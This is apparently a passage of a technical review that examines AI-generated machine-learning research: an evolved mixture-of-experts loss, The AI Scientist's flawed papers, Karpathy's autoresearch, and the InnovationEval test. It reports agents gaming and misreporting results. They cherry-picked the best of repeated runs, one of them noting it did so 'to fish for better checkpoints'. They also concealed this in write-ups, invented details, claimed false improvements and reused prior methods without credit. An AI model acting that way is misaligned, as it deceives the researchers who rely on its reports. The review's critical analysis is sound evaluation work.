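This is the slope of an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability evenly and gets stronger as the shortfall grows. An expert's own share f_i affects the slope only through the total D, so the bonus does not push each neglected expert directly. Two experts with the same average probability get the same push even if one receives no tokens.

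The entropy bonus can even push probability in the wrong direction. Suppose one of 64 experts has a probability of 0.03 for every token, but eight others always score higher, and those top eight places are spread evenly over the other 63 experts across tokens. The first expert receives no tokens, yet its average probability is the highest in the layer, because the others average about 0.0154. The entropy bonus therefore lowers the probability of the only expert below the floor. The standard penalty would raise it, since that expert's f is 0.

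Lange and colleagues' description of the term also no longer matches the formula. In a June 2026 entry for the Humies, an award for evolutionary computing, they wrote that the term targets under-specialised experts only when the routing entropy indicates concentration. But s(P) never falls below 0.5, so the term is positive whenever any expert is below the floor. The comment in the evolved code gives the correct range for s(P), 0.5 to 1.5.

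### How strong the push is

Each token in these models must go to eight different experts, so the worst possible collapse is a layer in which the same eight experts receive every token. If those eight also split all the probability equally, and shares sum to 1, the standard penalty is 64 × 8 × (1/8) × (1/8) = 8. The other 56 experts each fall short by the full τ of 0.001, so D is 0.056. The entropy is log 8, half of log 64, so s(P) is 1. The new term is therefore 0.0056, about 1,400 times smaller than the standard one.

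With the numbers in the listing, the new term becomes ten times larger, at 0.056, and the standard term eight times larger, at 64, so the comparison hardly changes.

The penalties' gradients matter more than their values. Because the probabilities sum to 1, only the differences between slopes affect the router. Between a busy expert and a neglected one, the standard penalty's slopes differ by N times the difference in the experts' shares, and the new term's slopes differ by 0.1 · D · log(P_busy/P_neglected)/log N. The table gives these differences for three layers, using the listing's version of the standard penalty and both values of the floor, applied to shares that sum to 1.

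| State of the layer | Standard penalty | New term, τ = 0.01 | New term, τ = 0.001 | Standard ÷ new, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts get all tokens and hold 80% of the probability | 64 | 0.045 | 0.0045 | 1,400 |
| Half the experts get 0.5 of an equal share, half get 1.5, with probabilities to match | 8 | 0.0018 | 0 | 4,300 |
| One expert gets no tokens and has a probability of 0.001, the rest are equal | 8.1 | 0.0007 | 0.00007 | 12,000 |

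The strength λ multiplies both terms, so raising it does not change these ratios. The optimiser, AdamW, does not change them either, because it rescales the combined gradient without changing the proportions of its parts.

Extreme probabilities strengthen the new term only a little, because they enter through a logarithm. If the eight favoured experts held practically all the probability and every other expert had one millionth, the difference under the standard penalty would still be about 400 times as large as under the new term. The standard penalty is also still active whenever the new term applies. An expert below the listed floor gets less than 64 per cent of an equal share, so its standard slope is at least 2.9 lower than that of an expert with an equal share.

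Adding the term is therefore much like raising λ by a tenth of a per cent or less. Such a small change can still alter the final scores of a long training run, as a new seed would, because tiny differences early on lead to different rounding, different expert choices and eventually different weights. With a single pair of runs, we can't tell whether the term is useful or only disturbed the training in this way.

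### The case for a safety net

Lange and colleagues call the term a "safety net" for cases where the standard penalty looks balanced even though a few experts receive almost nothing. They are right about the penalty's value. If one expert out of 64 is dead and the others share the work and the probability equally, the penalty, calculated with shares that sum to 1, is 64/63, or about 1.016, compared with 1 for a perfect balance. Someone watching that number during training would probably miss the dead expert.

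Other common measures have a similar weakness. Li, Jin and colleagues point out that MaxVio, the dominant measure of router collapse, shows only whether some expert gets far more tokens than average. In the same example, the busiest expert is only 1.6 per cent above average, so MaxVio is 0.016. A sum of shortfalls would be useful to monitor alongside these measures, and it needs no gradient for monitoring.

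The slope of the standard penalty does favour the dead expert, by 8.1, as the last row of the table shows. The difficulty comes from the softmax, which multiplies the gradient reaching each expert's raw score by that expert's own probability. If the probability is close to zero, the score hardly moves, whatever the slope. The entropy bonus's gradient passes through the same softmax and shrinks in the same way.

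The paper illustrates the safety net by plotting gradients against token allocation in a layer with two experts. The term max(0, τ − f) has a slope of −1 with respect to the allocation f whenever f is below the floor τ, but training passes no gradient through f. Such a plot shows how the formula would respond if tokens could move smoothly between experts, and does not measure the gradient a router received in any training run.

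An example with two experts also makes the term look more important than it is with 64. The listing's rule would set the floor at 0.32 for two experts. If one of them has 2 per cent of the tokens and of the probability, the entropy bonus alone contributes a slope difference of 0.17, about one eleventh of the 1.92 from the standard penalty, and a reader could reasonably expect it to matter. In the three 64-expert layers above, the ratio is between 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 12,000.

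A small edit, comparing the floor with the probability P_i instead of the share f_i, would give the term the direct push that its comment describes. *LoRA-Mixer* (2025) notes that implementations usually replace the hard count with a smooth substitute like this. For the dead expert in the table, the direct part of the slope would be about 0.05, some 75 times the present push. The standard penalty would still be about 160 times stronger, so the coefficient of 0.1 would also need to rise for the term to have much influence. This version would miss an expert that has a reasonable probability but never reaches the top eight.

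### Replications and missing tests

No independent test of this loss appears to have been published by early December 2026. In the Humies entry, Lange and colleagues call the work independently reproducible and write that any researcher can install the system and run the same experiments. The software's package page, Sakana AI's *Automated Scientific Evolution*, lists four examples, none of which trains a mixture-of-experts model: circle packing, the game 2048, counting primes and generating surprising text. A researcher who relied on those examples would have to rebuild the evaluator, although the paper gives the loss function and most training settings.

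Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested the search method in *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*. They took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper and simply asked a language model for many separate programs, which matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. They suggest that part of the success of such systems comes from how people set up the problem. The balancing loss was not among the nine, but its search was short and began from a strong human design, so the same may be true of it.

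The choice of baseline also limits the claim. Sakana AI calls the standard penalty state of the art and credits it to DeepSeek's team, while the paper traces it to a 2017 design and mentions its use in Qwen 3. Neither compares the new term with the method in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, which adds no balancing gradient. That method had already achieved better balance and performance than the standard penalty in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The larger model was trained on ten times as many tokens as ShinkaEvolve's large model.

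Without its new term, the evolved loss is the standard penalty, so the comparison with the baseline was an ablation of the whole term if the rest of the code was the same. However, the comparison was not repeated. The paper's ablation section tests how the search system chooses parent programs, language models and novel proposals, using circle packing as the task.

Repeated runs with and without the term would show whether the gain is real. A useful control would be a third version that keeps the same loss but treats s(P) as a constant when calculating gradients. The printed loss would still include the new term, but the term would not affect the weights. Any advantage over the baseline could then only come from chance, and its spread across seeds would show how large a chance difference can be.

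If the real term did better than both, two more versions could help explain why. One would use a fixed entropy bonus of the same average strength, to test whether the shortfall D matters. The other would apply the floor to P_i, to test whether a direct push works better. Recording D in every layer would show how often the term was active. That frequency matters for the reported pattern because a higher λ gives the new term more weight but should also leave fewer experts below the floor.

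These tests don't need the large model. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, so one run of the small model takes about a seventieth as much compute as a run of the large one. Running ten seeds for each of the three main versions on the small model would take less than half the compute of a single large run.

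## A denoiser and a regulariser in papers by The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's research agent, writes the experiment and the paper as well as the component. Two of its papers propose a denoising network and a regulariser, and in both the code differs from the formula in the text. Workshop reviewers recommended accepting the paper on the regulariser. The system's makers then read the code and found that it penalised a different quantity from the one in the paper, and that many of the test examples were also in the training data.

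### Two versions of the system

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), some of whom also worked on DiscoPOP, presented the first version in *The AI Scientist*. A person supplies a small working training program, the template. A language model proposes changes to it and searches a database of papers for similar work. A coding assistant then edits the template, runs up to five experiments one after another, keeps notes and fills in a blank conference paper section by section. An automated reviewer based on GPT-4o scores the result. Each paper cost less than $15. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the system produced 51 ideas and 38 complete papers from one template. The papers' average score was 3.82, on a scale where 6 means "weak accept".

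Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe the second version, which needs no template. It writes its own program and explores many variants at once, debugging those that crash and refining those that run. It works in four stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. After each stage, the system reruns the best program with several seeds. For the papers discussed here, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code and GPT-4o judged the results. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, describes both versions, with newer models in the second.

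### The two-branch denoiser

For a detailed review, the makers of The AI Scientist chose a paper by its first version on "adaptive dual-scale denoising" for diffusion models. To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to real examples, and a network learns to predict that noise. To generate a new example, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, with 100 steps in this paper. Each example here was a point on a plane, so the input was two coordinates. Together, the points formed a circle, a dinosaur, a line or two crescent moons.

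The paper's rationale is that ordinary denoisers struggle to capture the overall shape and the fine detail together. The AI Scientist therefore used two networks. The "global" branch receives the noisy point x, and the "local" branch receives an "upscaled" version, Wx + b, in which a learned layer turns the two coordinates into four numbers. A third, smaller network looks only at the step number t and produces two weights that sum to 1. The predicted noise is

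ε(x, t) = w₁(t) · ε_global(x, t) + w₂(t) · ε_local(Wx + b, t).

With shorter names, the code for the local branch is:

```
up = upscale(x)      # four numbers per point
local_in = [embed1(up[:, 0]), embed2(up[:, 1]), embed_t(t)]
local_out = local_network(local_in)
```

The calculation uses only the first two of the upscaling layer's four outputs. Lu and colleagues found this error and concluded that the upscaling is in effect an ordinary linear layer with two inputs and two outputs, which the code they print confirms. Of the layer's 12 adjustable numbers (eight weights and four biases), six have no effect on the output and receive no gradient. The code also creates a `downscale` layer that the printed calculation never uses.

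Using all four numbers would not have produced a finer scale either, because each is a weighted sum of the same two coordinates plus a constant. The local branch would capture finer detail only if the layer enlarged the coordinates, because the next step turns them into sines and cosines, which change faster from point to point when the coordinates are scaled up. But no term in the loss specifically favours enlarging them. With PyTorch's default starting weights, the layer shrinks the spread of the points to about 58 per cent of its original size on average, so the "local" branch typically starts as the coarser of the two.

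The paper plots the learned weights against the step number and interprets the curves as a changing balance between global and local features. The weights are also weaker evidence of this than they seem, because the loss depends only on the weighted sum and each branch can scale its own output. A branch with a weight of 0.2 and an output of 10 contributes 2, while one with a weight of 0.8 and an output of 1 contributes 0.8. To show which branch matters more, the plot would have to use each weight multiplied by its branch's output.

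Lu and colleagues doubted the paper's explanation too. They suggested that the design works like a mixture of experts, which might learn separate global and local branches, but said this needed more rigorous study. The resemblance to a mixture of experts is loose, because every point at a given step gets the same weights and both branches always run. A simpler possibility is that two networks can fit more than one network can. Training time roughly doubled, from 37 to 75 seconds, and the paper doesn't compare the design with a single network of twice the size.

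The paper describes the algorithm less precisely than the makers claimed when they praised it. The formula gives the local branch all four numbers, and the text gives the two branches different input sizes, but in the code the sizes are the same. The weight network has two layers in the paper's formula and three in the final code. A comment in the code mentions an additional hidden layer, so that formula probably describes an earlier version.

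### Results for the denoiser

The paper measures quality by estimating the KL divergence, which is 0 when the generated points follow the same distribution as the real ones and grows as the two distributions differ more.

| Design | Circle | Dinosaur | Line | Moons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One branch (baseline) | 0.354 | 0.989 | 0.161 | 0.090 |
| Two branches, equal fixed weights | 0.369 | 0.820 | 0.172 | 0.100 |
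| Two branches, learned weights | 0.347 | 0.871 | 0.155 | 0.096 |
| Same, run used to study the weights | 0.361 | 1.034 | 0.148 | 0.100 |
| Learned weights, deeper weight network | 0.345 | 0.862 | 0.153 | 0.093 |

The headline result is a 12.8 per cent reduction on the dinosaur shape, from 0.989 to 0.862. Fixed weights gave a 17.1 per cent reduction, so the learned weighting, which the paper calls its key innovation, made the result worse on the shape where the gain was largest. On the other three shapes, fixed weights did worse than the baseline.

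The third and fourth rows give an idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The paper mentions no design change between these two runs, only that the later one examined how the weights behave. If the design was the same, the dinosaur score moved by 0.163, more than the headline gain of 0.127, and the circle score moved by 0.014, more than the claimed gain of 0.009. The paper reports a single fixed seed and no repeated runs, so none of these gains is well supported. Lu and colleagues nevertheless listed good empirical results among the paper's strengths.

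They also found invented details. According to the paper, the experiments ran on V100 chips, but the machine had H100s, and the system had no way of knowing which it was using. It also guessed the PyTorch version without checking.

On the moons dataset, the divergence worsened from 0.090 to 0.093, but the paper calls this a "3.3% improvement". Its conclusion also says the divergence fell on all four datasets. The paper has more minor faults as well. Its bibliography has only nine entries, it keeps labels such as "Run 2" from the logs, and it includes results for every intermediate experiment.

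Lu and colleagues found that the main numbers in the results table matched the experiment logs exactly after rounding. The paper's conclusion was still false, because the same table showed that results on the moons dataset had got worse.

The automated reviewer gave the paper a score of 5 and recommended rejection. It fairly criticised the computing cost, the simple datasets and the lack of theory. It also criticised the paper for not clearly explaining its "autoencoder aggregator", which the paper doesn't have. The makers credit the reviewer with asking how the upscaling affects the local branch, but the review printed in their case study doesn't contain that question. They judged The AI Scientist to be at about the level of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not fully understand why it works.

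### From an idea to a different penalty

The second version's best-known paper is about compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Someone who has learned what 3, 4 and + mean can work out 3 + 4 without having seen that sum. The system's original plan was to penalise a network when its internal representations departed from expected compositional structures, and to test this on standard compositional generalisation benchmarks and on translation.

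The finished paper uses only simple arithmetic, and its penalty has no expected structure in it. The network is an LSTM, which reads an expression one character at a time and updates a list of numbers, its hidden state, after each. Writing h_t for the hidden state after character t, and T for the number of characters, the penalty is

L_comp = (1/(T − 1)) · Σ ‖h_{t+1} − h_t‖².

The sum runs over successive pairs of states. The program multiplies the penalty by a strength λ and adds the result to the main loss, the squared error of the predicted answer.

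According to the paper, keeping these changes small encourages additive representations, a simple form of compositionality, but this does not follow. In an additive representation, each character adds its own fixed vector to the state, and L_comp is then the average squared length of those vectors. The penalty therefore pushes the vectors towards zero. It reaches its minimum of 0 when the state stays the same whatever characters the network reads.

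Consistency across contexts would make a representation compositional. For example, reading "+4" should have a similar effect after 3 as after 5. L_comp compares only neighbouring states within one expression, so a network that adds and a network that memorises every answer separately could have the same penalty.

The code penalises something else again:

```
hidden_states = embedding(expression)
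penalty = ((hidden_states[:, 1:] - hidden_states[:, :-1]) ** 2).mean()
loss = task_loss + lam * penalty
```

An embedding is a table with one learned vector for each character, which the network looks up before the LSTM runs, so the vector for 3 is the same wherever 3 appears. The variable is named `hidden_states`, which may have caused the mistake in the text. Yamada and colleagues found the difference when they reviewed the code, and called the paper's description unclear and potentially misleading.

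For the expression 3+4, this code pulls the vectors for 3 and 4 towards the vector for +. Since every digit appears next to operators, the penalty pulls all the digit vectors towards the operator vectors and so towards one another. But the network has to tell the digits apart to get the answer right, so if the penalty has any real effect, it is likely to be harmful.

The network can also lower the penalty without changing any predictions. Dividing every embedding by 10 and multiplying the LSTM's input weights by 10, for example, makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Rescaling alone could therefore produce the falling penalty that the paper takes as a sign of growing compositionality. Yamada and colleagues similarly objected that the paper had never shown that a lower penalty means more compositionality.

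The penalty's strength also differs, because the formula sums the squared differences over all 64 entries of each vector, while the code averages them, which makes the result 64 times smaller. The paper's usual setting of λ = 0.1 therefore corresponds to about 0.0016 in the formula. A reader who rebuilt the method from the text would penalise the wrong quantity, and about 64 times too strongly.

Inspecting the gradients would have quickly revealed the first mismatch. The coded penalty depends only on the embedding table, so its gradient is zero for every weight in the LSTM. A penalty on the LSTM's hidden states would normally have a nonzero gradient for those weights.

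### Test expressions that the network had already seen

The paper reports a negative result. The baseline reached about 84 per cent accuracy on the test set, where an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.5 of the true value. Higher values of λ reduced the penalty but did not improve accuracy, and sometimes lowered it. The AI Scientist concluded that this kind of regularisation may not be enough to produce compositional generalisation.

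The experiment could not have shown that, because it hardly tested generalisation. The function that generates the data picks two numbers from 1 to 9 and one operator at random. Nothing in it keeps the 200 test expressions out of the 1,000 training expressions, although according to the paper none appeared in both sets. When Yamada and colleagues generated the data ten times with addition and multiplication, about 57 per cent of the test set overlapped with the training set.

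The true figure for that setting is almost certainly close to 100 per cent. Two operators allow only 2 × 81 = 162 expressions. The chance that 1,000 random training examples miss a particular expression is (161/162)^1000, or about 0.2 per cent, so about 99.8 per cent of test items also appear in the training data. The lower figure probably comes from counting each repeated test expression once, because 200 random draws contain about 115 different expressions, and 115 is 57 per cent of 200. Even with all four operators, about 95 per cent of test items would appear in the training data.

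The 84 per cent accuracy therefore mainly shows how well the network fitted expressions it had already seen. The penalty's effect on new combinations remains unknown. The effect of the penalty in the formula is also unknown, because the code did not use it.

A second finding, that more complex expressions made generalisation worse, has a similar weakness. The makers' published function for generating expressions always produces a single operator, so "more operators" apparently means a wider choice of operators, not longer expressions. Adding multiplication to that choice can raise the squared error simply because the answers are larger, since two digits sum to at most 18 but their product can reach 81.

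The makers also examined a version of the network with attention, which lets it weigh all the characters when it computes the answer. According to the paper's text, this version's accuracy was similar to the baseline's, but the paper's figure shows 100 per cent. In the makers' rerun, it scored 100 per cent and the baseline 85 per cent. With numbers from 10 to 19, its score fell to 56 per cent and the baseline's to 0.

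Yamada and colleagues concluded that the original task was too simple for the attention version. But even with the larger numbers, at least 90 per cent of the test expressions would appear in a training set of 1,000, since each operator still allows only 100 expressions. The networks probably failed because they had to predict much larger answers, up to 361 for products, to within 0.5.

### What the reviewers saw and what the code showed

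Sakana AI submitted this paper and two others to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", invites negative results. People had chosen three of about forty ideas, had the system carry out each one several times, and picked the best manuscript for each. According to the *Nature* article, one selection criterion was that the code correctly implemented the idea. No one edited the code or the text.

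The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones. They gave the paper on the regulariser scores of 6, 7 and 6, averaging 6.33, which placed it in about the top 45 per cent. The other two papers scored too low for acceptance. The AI Scientist's makers withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organisers beforehand. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* points out that the organisers therefore never held a final review, which could in theory have rejected it. The organisers later said that they would very probably have accepted it. The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions, compared with 32 per cent at the main conference.

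The makers published two of the three reviews and summarised all of them. The table compares these with the makers' own notes.

| Fault | Workshop reviewers | Makers, with the code |
|---|---|---|
| No clear reason why the penalty should help | All three asked for one | Noted it |
| Penalty applies to embeddings | Treated it as a penalty on hidden states | Found it |
| Test expressions also in the training data | Not mentioned | Found it, but probably underestimated it |
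| Expressions all the same length | One review describes varying lengths | Described the sequences as very short |
| Attention version much better than the text says | Not mentioned | Found it and reran the experiment |
| Listed settings differ from those used | Not mentioned | Found several |

The reviewers saw from the text that the formula was unjustified, but they could not have known that the code penalised embeddings. One reviewer, who gave the paper 7 with a confidence of 4 out of 5, praised the insight into why the regulariser failed, although the experiment had used a different regulariser. The other published review gave the paper 6 with a confidence of 2.

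Readers could have found some of the other faults without the code. The figure for the attention version was in the paper's supplement. Readers could also have suspected the overlap, because the paper gives "3+4" and "7*2" as examples, and single digits with four operators allow at most 400 expressions, far fewer than 1,000. So the makers' advantage came partly from the time they spent and from knowing how the system usually behaves.

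Their notes list many smaller errors. The supplement mentions ReLU, which the network does not use, and gives a dropout rate and λ values that differ from those in the experiments. One caption describes falling accuracy, but the figure shows rising loss. The paper also credits the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 paper, an error Sakana AI called embarrassing.

The makers of The AI Scientist gave the paper 5 out of 10 as a workshop submission, lower than any reviewer's score, and 4 as a conference submission. They still considered it technically sound, which is hard to defend if nearly every test expression was also in the training data, because the paper's title and conclusion are about generalisation.

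### An independent test

The makers chose which papers to present, so their examples don't show how the system usually performs. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first version themselves with GPT-4o. They asked it for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which predict what people will like, and supplied a template that learned from a standard collection of film ratings. They gave the system two ideas, and it added ten.

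All twelve ideas passed the novelty check, including well-known methods such as training on small batches. Five then failed to run because the system could not fix its coding errors. In the makers' tests on diffusion models, 17 of the 41 ideas that passed the novelty check got through the experiments with GPT-4o, compared with 38 of 49 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The failure rate Beel and colleagues found is therefore not unusually high for this system, and it probably depends heavily on the language model.

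The clearest error was in a test of e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation divides the data into k parts, trains a model k times, holding out a different part for testing each time, and averages the results. The e-fold method saves energy by stopping after fewer rounds, e, once the estimate seems reliable. The experiment was supposed to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the system's code kept e at 2. The system also did not rerun the k-fold baseline, and e-fold then appeared to perform better.

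Beel and colleagues call this outcome impossible, since the method can save energy but cannot improve performance. Cross-validation only measures a model, so using fewer rounds makes the measurement rougher without improving the model. The system had five chances to edit this program. It added 818 characters in the first and changed nothing in the other four, so it never corrected the fixed setting.

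The seven ideas that ran produced seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. That is a worse fault than any in the denoiser paper, where the results table matched the logs. One paper claimed to have saved energy because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. Some manuscripts had missing figures, or placeholder text instead of a conclusion.

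The automated reviewer rejected all seven papers but did not identify their most serious faults. Its rejections were also weak evidence of poor quality, because it rejected nine of ten papers by human authors, including four of the five that a conference had accepted.

This was a small test, with one dataset, one template and one language model. A third-year student did the setup and coding, and Beel and colleagues acknowledge that a typical user would probably have more expertise. The e-fold error does not depend on these limitations, because the system wrote the faulty loop itself.

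### Newer models and agents

The failure rates above are for language models from 2024, and later models write much better code. In the *Nature* article, Lu and colleagues compared papers that the system produced with models released between 2023 and 2025, and the scores rose with the model's release date. But the scores came from a newer version of the automated reviewer, which reads the paper and not the code, so they can't show whether newer models describe their code more accurately. The reviewer also accepted about 52 per cent of the rejected papers in a test on 2025 conference submissions. The article still lists incorrect implementations of the main idea among the system's common failures.

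Checks against the code suggest that some faults have become less common faster than others. In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), the makers of another research agent compared its unedited papers with the code and results. They found no citations to non-existent works and no methods that leaked test data, though other errors remained.

In *ScientistOne* (2026), the makers of a competing system examined 15 papers by the second version of The AI Scientist. None of the papers' 159 references was invented, which they attribute to The AI Scientist retrieving references from a database before writing. But the method described in the text matched the code in only five papers, compared with 14 of 15 for their own system. They say the low score is partly due to tuning code left in the submitted files, which their check counted as a mismatch, so the score overstates how often the component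 itself was wrong.

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) reports that general coding agents also depart from their plans. What they ran did not match what they had planned in 17.9 per cent of cases for Claude Code, 20.5 per cent for Codex and 33.3 per cent for Kimi Code. These figures aren't comparable with the five papers out of 15, because they measure a different kind of mismatch, but the loop that was meant to vary e and kept it at 2 is the same sort of error.

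## Agents set to improve an existing model: which gains survived re-testing

An agent that starts from a working training program has an easier job than The AI Scientist, because a person has already written the code and chosen the measure of success. In March 2026, one such agent found about 20 changes that improved a small language model, and together they also sped up the training of a larger one. Newer agents did worse when they had to invent a method. In one test, they repeated almost identical training runs and reported the luckiest results, and little of the improvement remained once researchers corrected for this.

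### Karpathy's autoresearch

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a small language model with public training code. His autoresearch system lets an agent edit training code like this and test the results. According to a post on Garry's List, the system has three files: `prepare.py`, which sets up the data and never changes; `train.py`, about 630 lines containing the model and training loop, which the agent can edit; and `program.md`, which contains the human's instructions.

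The agent makes a change, trains the model for up to five minutes and measures the validation loss, the loss on text kept out of training. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change and starts the next attempt from the new version.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. It was working on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied all the changes to a 24-layer one. According to gu-log's blog post *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the time the larger model needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11 per cent, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The post also says that the gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes.

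Many of the improvements corrected oversights. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, another account of the experiment, lists a missing multiplier in the attention layers and missing regularisation on the value embeddings (learned vectors that the model mixes into those layers). It also lists an attention window that was too narrow and poor choices of starting weights, optimiser settings and weight decay.

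The missing multiplier is the easiest of these to check by hand. An attention layer scores each earlier token by how well its "key" vector matches the current token's "query" vector, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Before this scoring, Karpathy's code rescaled all queries and keys to a fixed length, which keeps the scores from growing too large. But it also prevents training from raising the scores by making the vectors longer, so without a multiplier, attention can be spread over too many tokens.

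Suppose there are 100 tokens, and the relevant one scores 2 points higher than each of the others. Its weight is e²/(e² + 99), or about 7 per cent. Multiplying all the scores by 3 increases the lead to 6 points and the weight to 80 per cent. The agent's change therefore has a clear mathematical reason, but it is not new, because a multiplier is often used with this kind of rescaling.

Garry's List also covers a shorter run, in which the agent kept the changes from 15 of 83 experiments. Nearly all the visible changes are to settings. The agent halved the batch from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, raised two learning rates, slowed the start of training and changed how far back some layers could attend. None of the visible changes is a new activation function, loss or regulariser.

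Some of these settings may suit only short runs. The reason noted for the smaller batch is "more steps", because halving the batch gives the model about twice as many updates in five minutes. A two-hour run includes plenty of updates either way, and a larger batch might work better there because its gradients are less noisy.

### How many changes luck would keep

A search that keeps every new best result will keep some useless changes. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect, and chance alone moved the measured loss. The second run would beat the first half the time, the third would be the best of three a third of the time, and so on. The expected number of kept changes is

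1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1.

In 83 experiments, including the baseline, luck alone would lead the agent to keep about four changes, however large the chance variation is. The agent kept about 20, far more than luck would be likely to produce, but several of them could still be useless.

The transfer test on the larger model is better evidence, but the 11 per cent gain is for all the changes together, so a useless or slightly harmful change would go unnoticed. Removing one change at a time from the larger model would take 20 more runs of under two hours each, plus repeats for the small effects.

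The reason for the gain hardly matters to someone who only wants a faster training program, since the new version is faster either way. It does matter when moving one of the changes to another program, where the old settings may already have been better.

### Other searches with a fixed score

A second favourable case comes from safety training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known faults of language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and tried to improve the model's scores on safety benchmarks without making it less capable.

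The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These transfer tests are broader than Karpathy's, which used a single larger model.

The best agent methods also beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. That comparison is less informative about who has better ideas, because a researcher who trained one model after another for 30 minutes each could test at most 16 versions in eight hours, while an automated search can run for much longer. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results, which suggests that the agents weren't short of workable ideas for these tasks.

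The ideas that work are usually not new. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 solutions by agents to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts by one model at one task. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions into eight categories using the code changes and the agents' notes, and people then reviewed those it had labelled novel. Only three of the 252 (1.2 per cent) kept the label. Most solutions combined established techniques, as Karpathy's agent did. When agents departed from standard techniques, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the evaluation than to produce a new method that held up.

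### InnovationEval: inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results of InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI. Two agents, one running on Anthropic's Fable 5 and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each had to invent a new method of post-training, the stage that follows a language model's general training on text. The method had to beat a strong existing baseline. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

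The researchers compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve performance, although its write-up reported an improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, apparently by copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. The method also made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15 per cent.

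Both agents had inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. They submitted the best result for each dataset, according to *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), whose own study concerns real numbers that agents attribute to the wrong experiment. Fable 5 wrote during its work that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's did not mention them.

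Owen and Bye say the transcripts show that both models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. They leave open whether this was intentional cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour, but the effect on the scores is the same in each case.

The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail but barely mentioned the earlier work behind them. The descriptions were accurate, but they would mislead a reader about where the score came from, because the mechanisms contributed little to it.

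Some later models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. The researchers also gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these attempts matched the original SDPO, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle.

The first version of InnovationEval uses a single, demanding target method, SDPO. People published SDPO because it worked, and most research projects do not produce a method as good. A fairer comparison of agents and people would need several targets, and results from human researchers with the same budget and no guarantee that a good method existed.

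### How the best of several equal runs looks like progress

The size of the bias is easy to calculate. Suppose a new method and the baseline both have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and scores vary by chance between runs with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. An agent trains the new method n times and reports the best run, but trains the baseline only once.

The chance that all n runs score less than z points above 60 is Φ(z)ⁿ, where Φ is the standard normal probability. For ten runs and z = 1.5, this is 0.933¹⁰, or almost exactly one half, so the best of ten equal runs will beat 61.5 per cent about half the time. The chance that it beats the baseline is 10/11, because all 11 runs are equally likely to score highest and ten of them belong to the new method.

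| Runs of the new method | Average lead of the best run, in points | Chance that it beats one baseline run | Standard error of the average of all runs, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 67% | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 83% | 0.45 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 91% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 95% | 0.22 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 0.10 |

Rerunning would have been good practice if the agents had averaged the results, because more runs make the average more reliable. The problem is that they reported the maximum, which becomes more misleading as runs are added.

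Choosing the best run separately for each dataset makes the bias larger. Suppose there are four datasets and chance affects each one independently. Averaging the four scores cuts the chance variation in half, so an agent that picks one run out of ten by its average score gains 0.77 points on average. An agent that picks the best run for each dataset gains 1.54 points. Its method also has a 68 per cent chance of beating the single baseline run on all four datasets, which would look like a consistent improvement, but usually no single trained model achieved all four scores.

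The agent can remove the bias by training the baseline ten times and choosing its best results in the same way, or by choosing a winner and then reporting only new runs of it. In the example, either change would bring the average lead to zero. The second is usually better because it also gives an unbiased estimate of how well the method performs.

### Jr. AI Scientist: stopping at the first improvement

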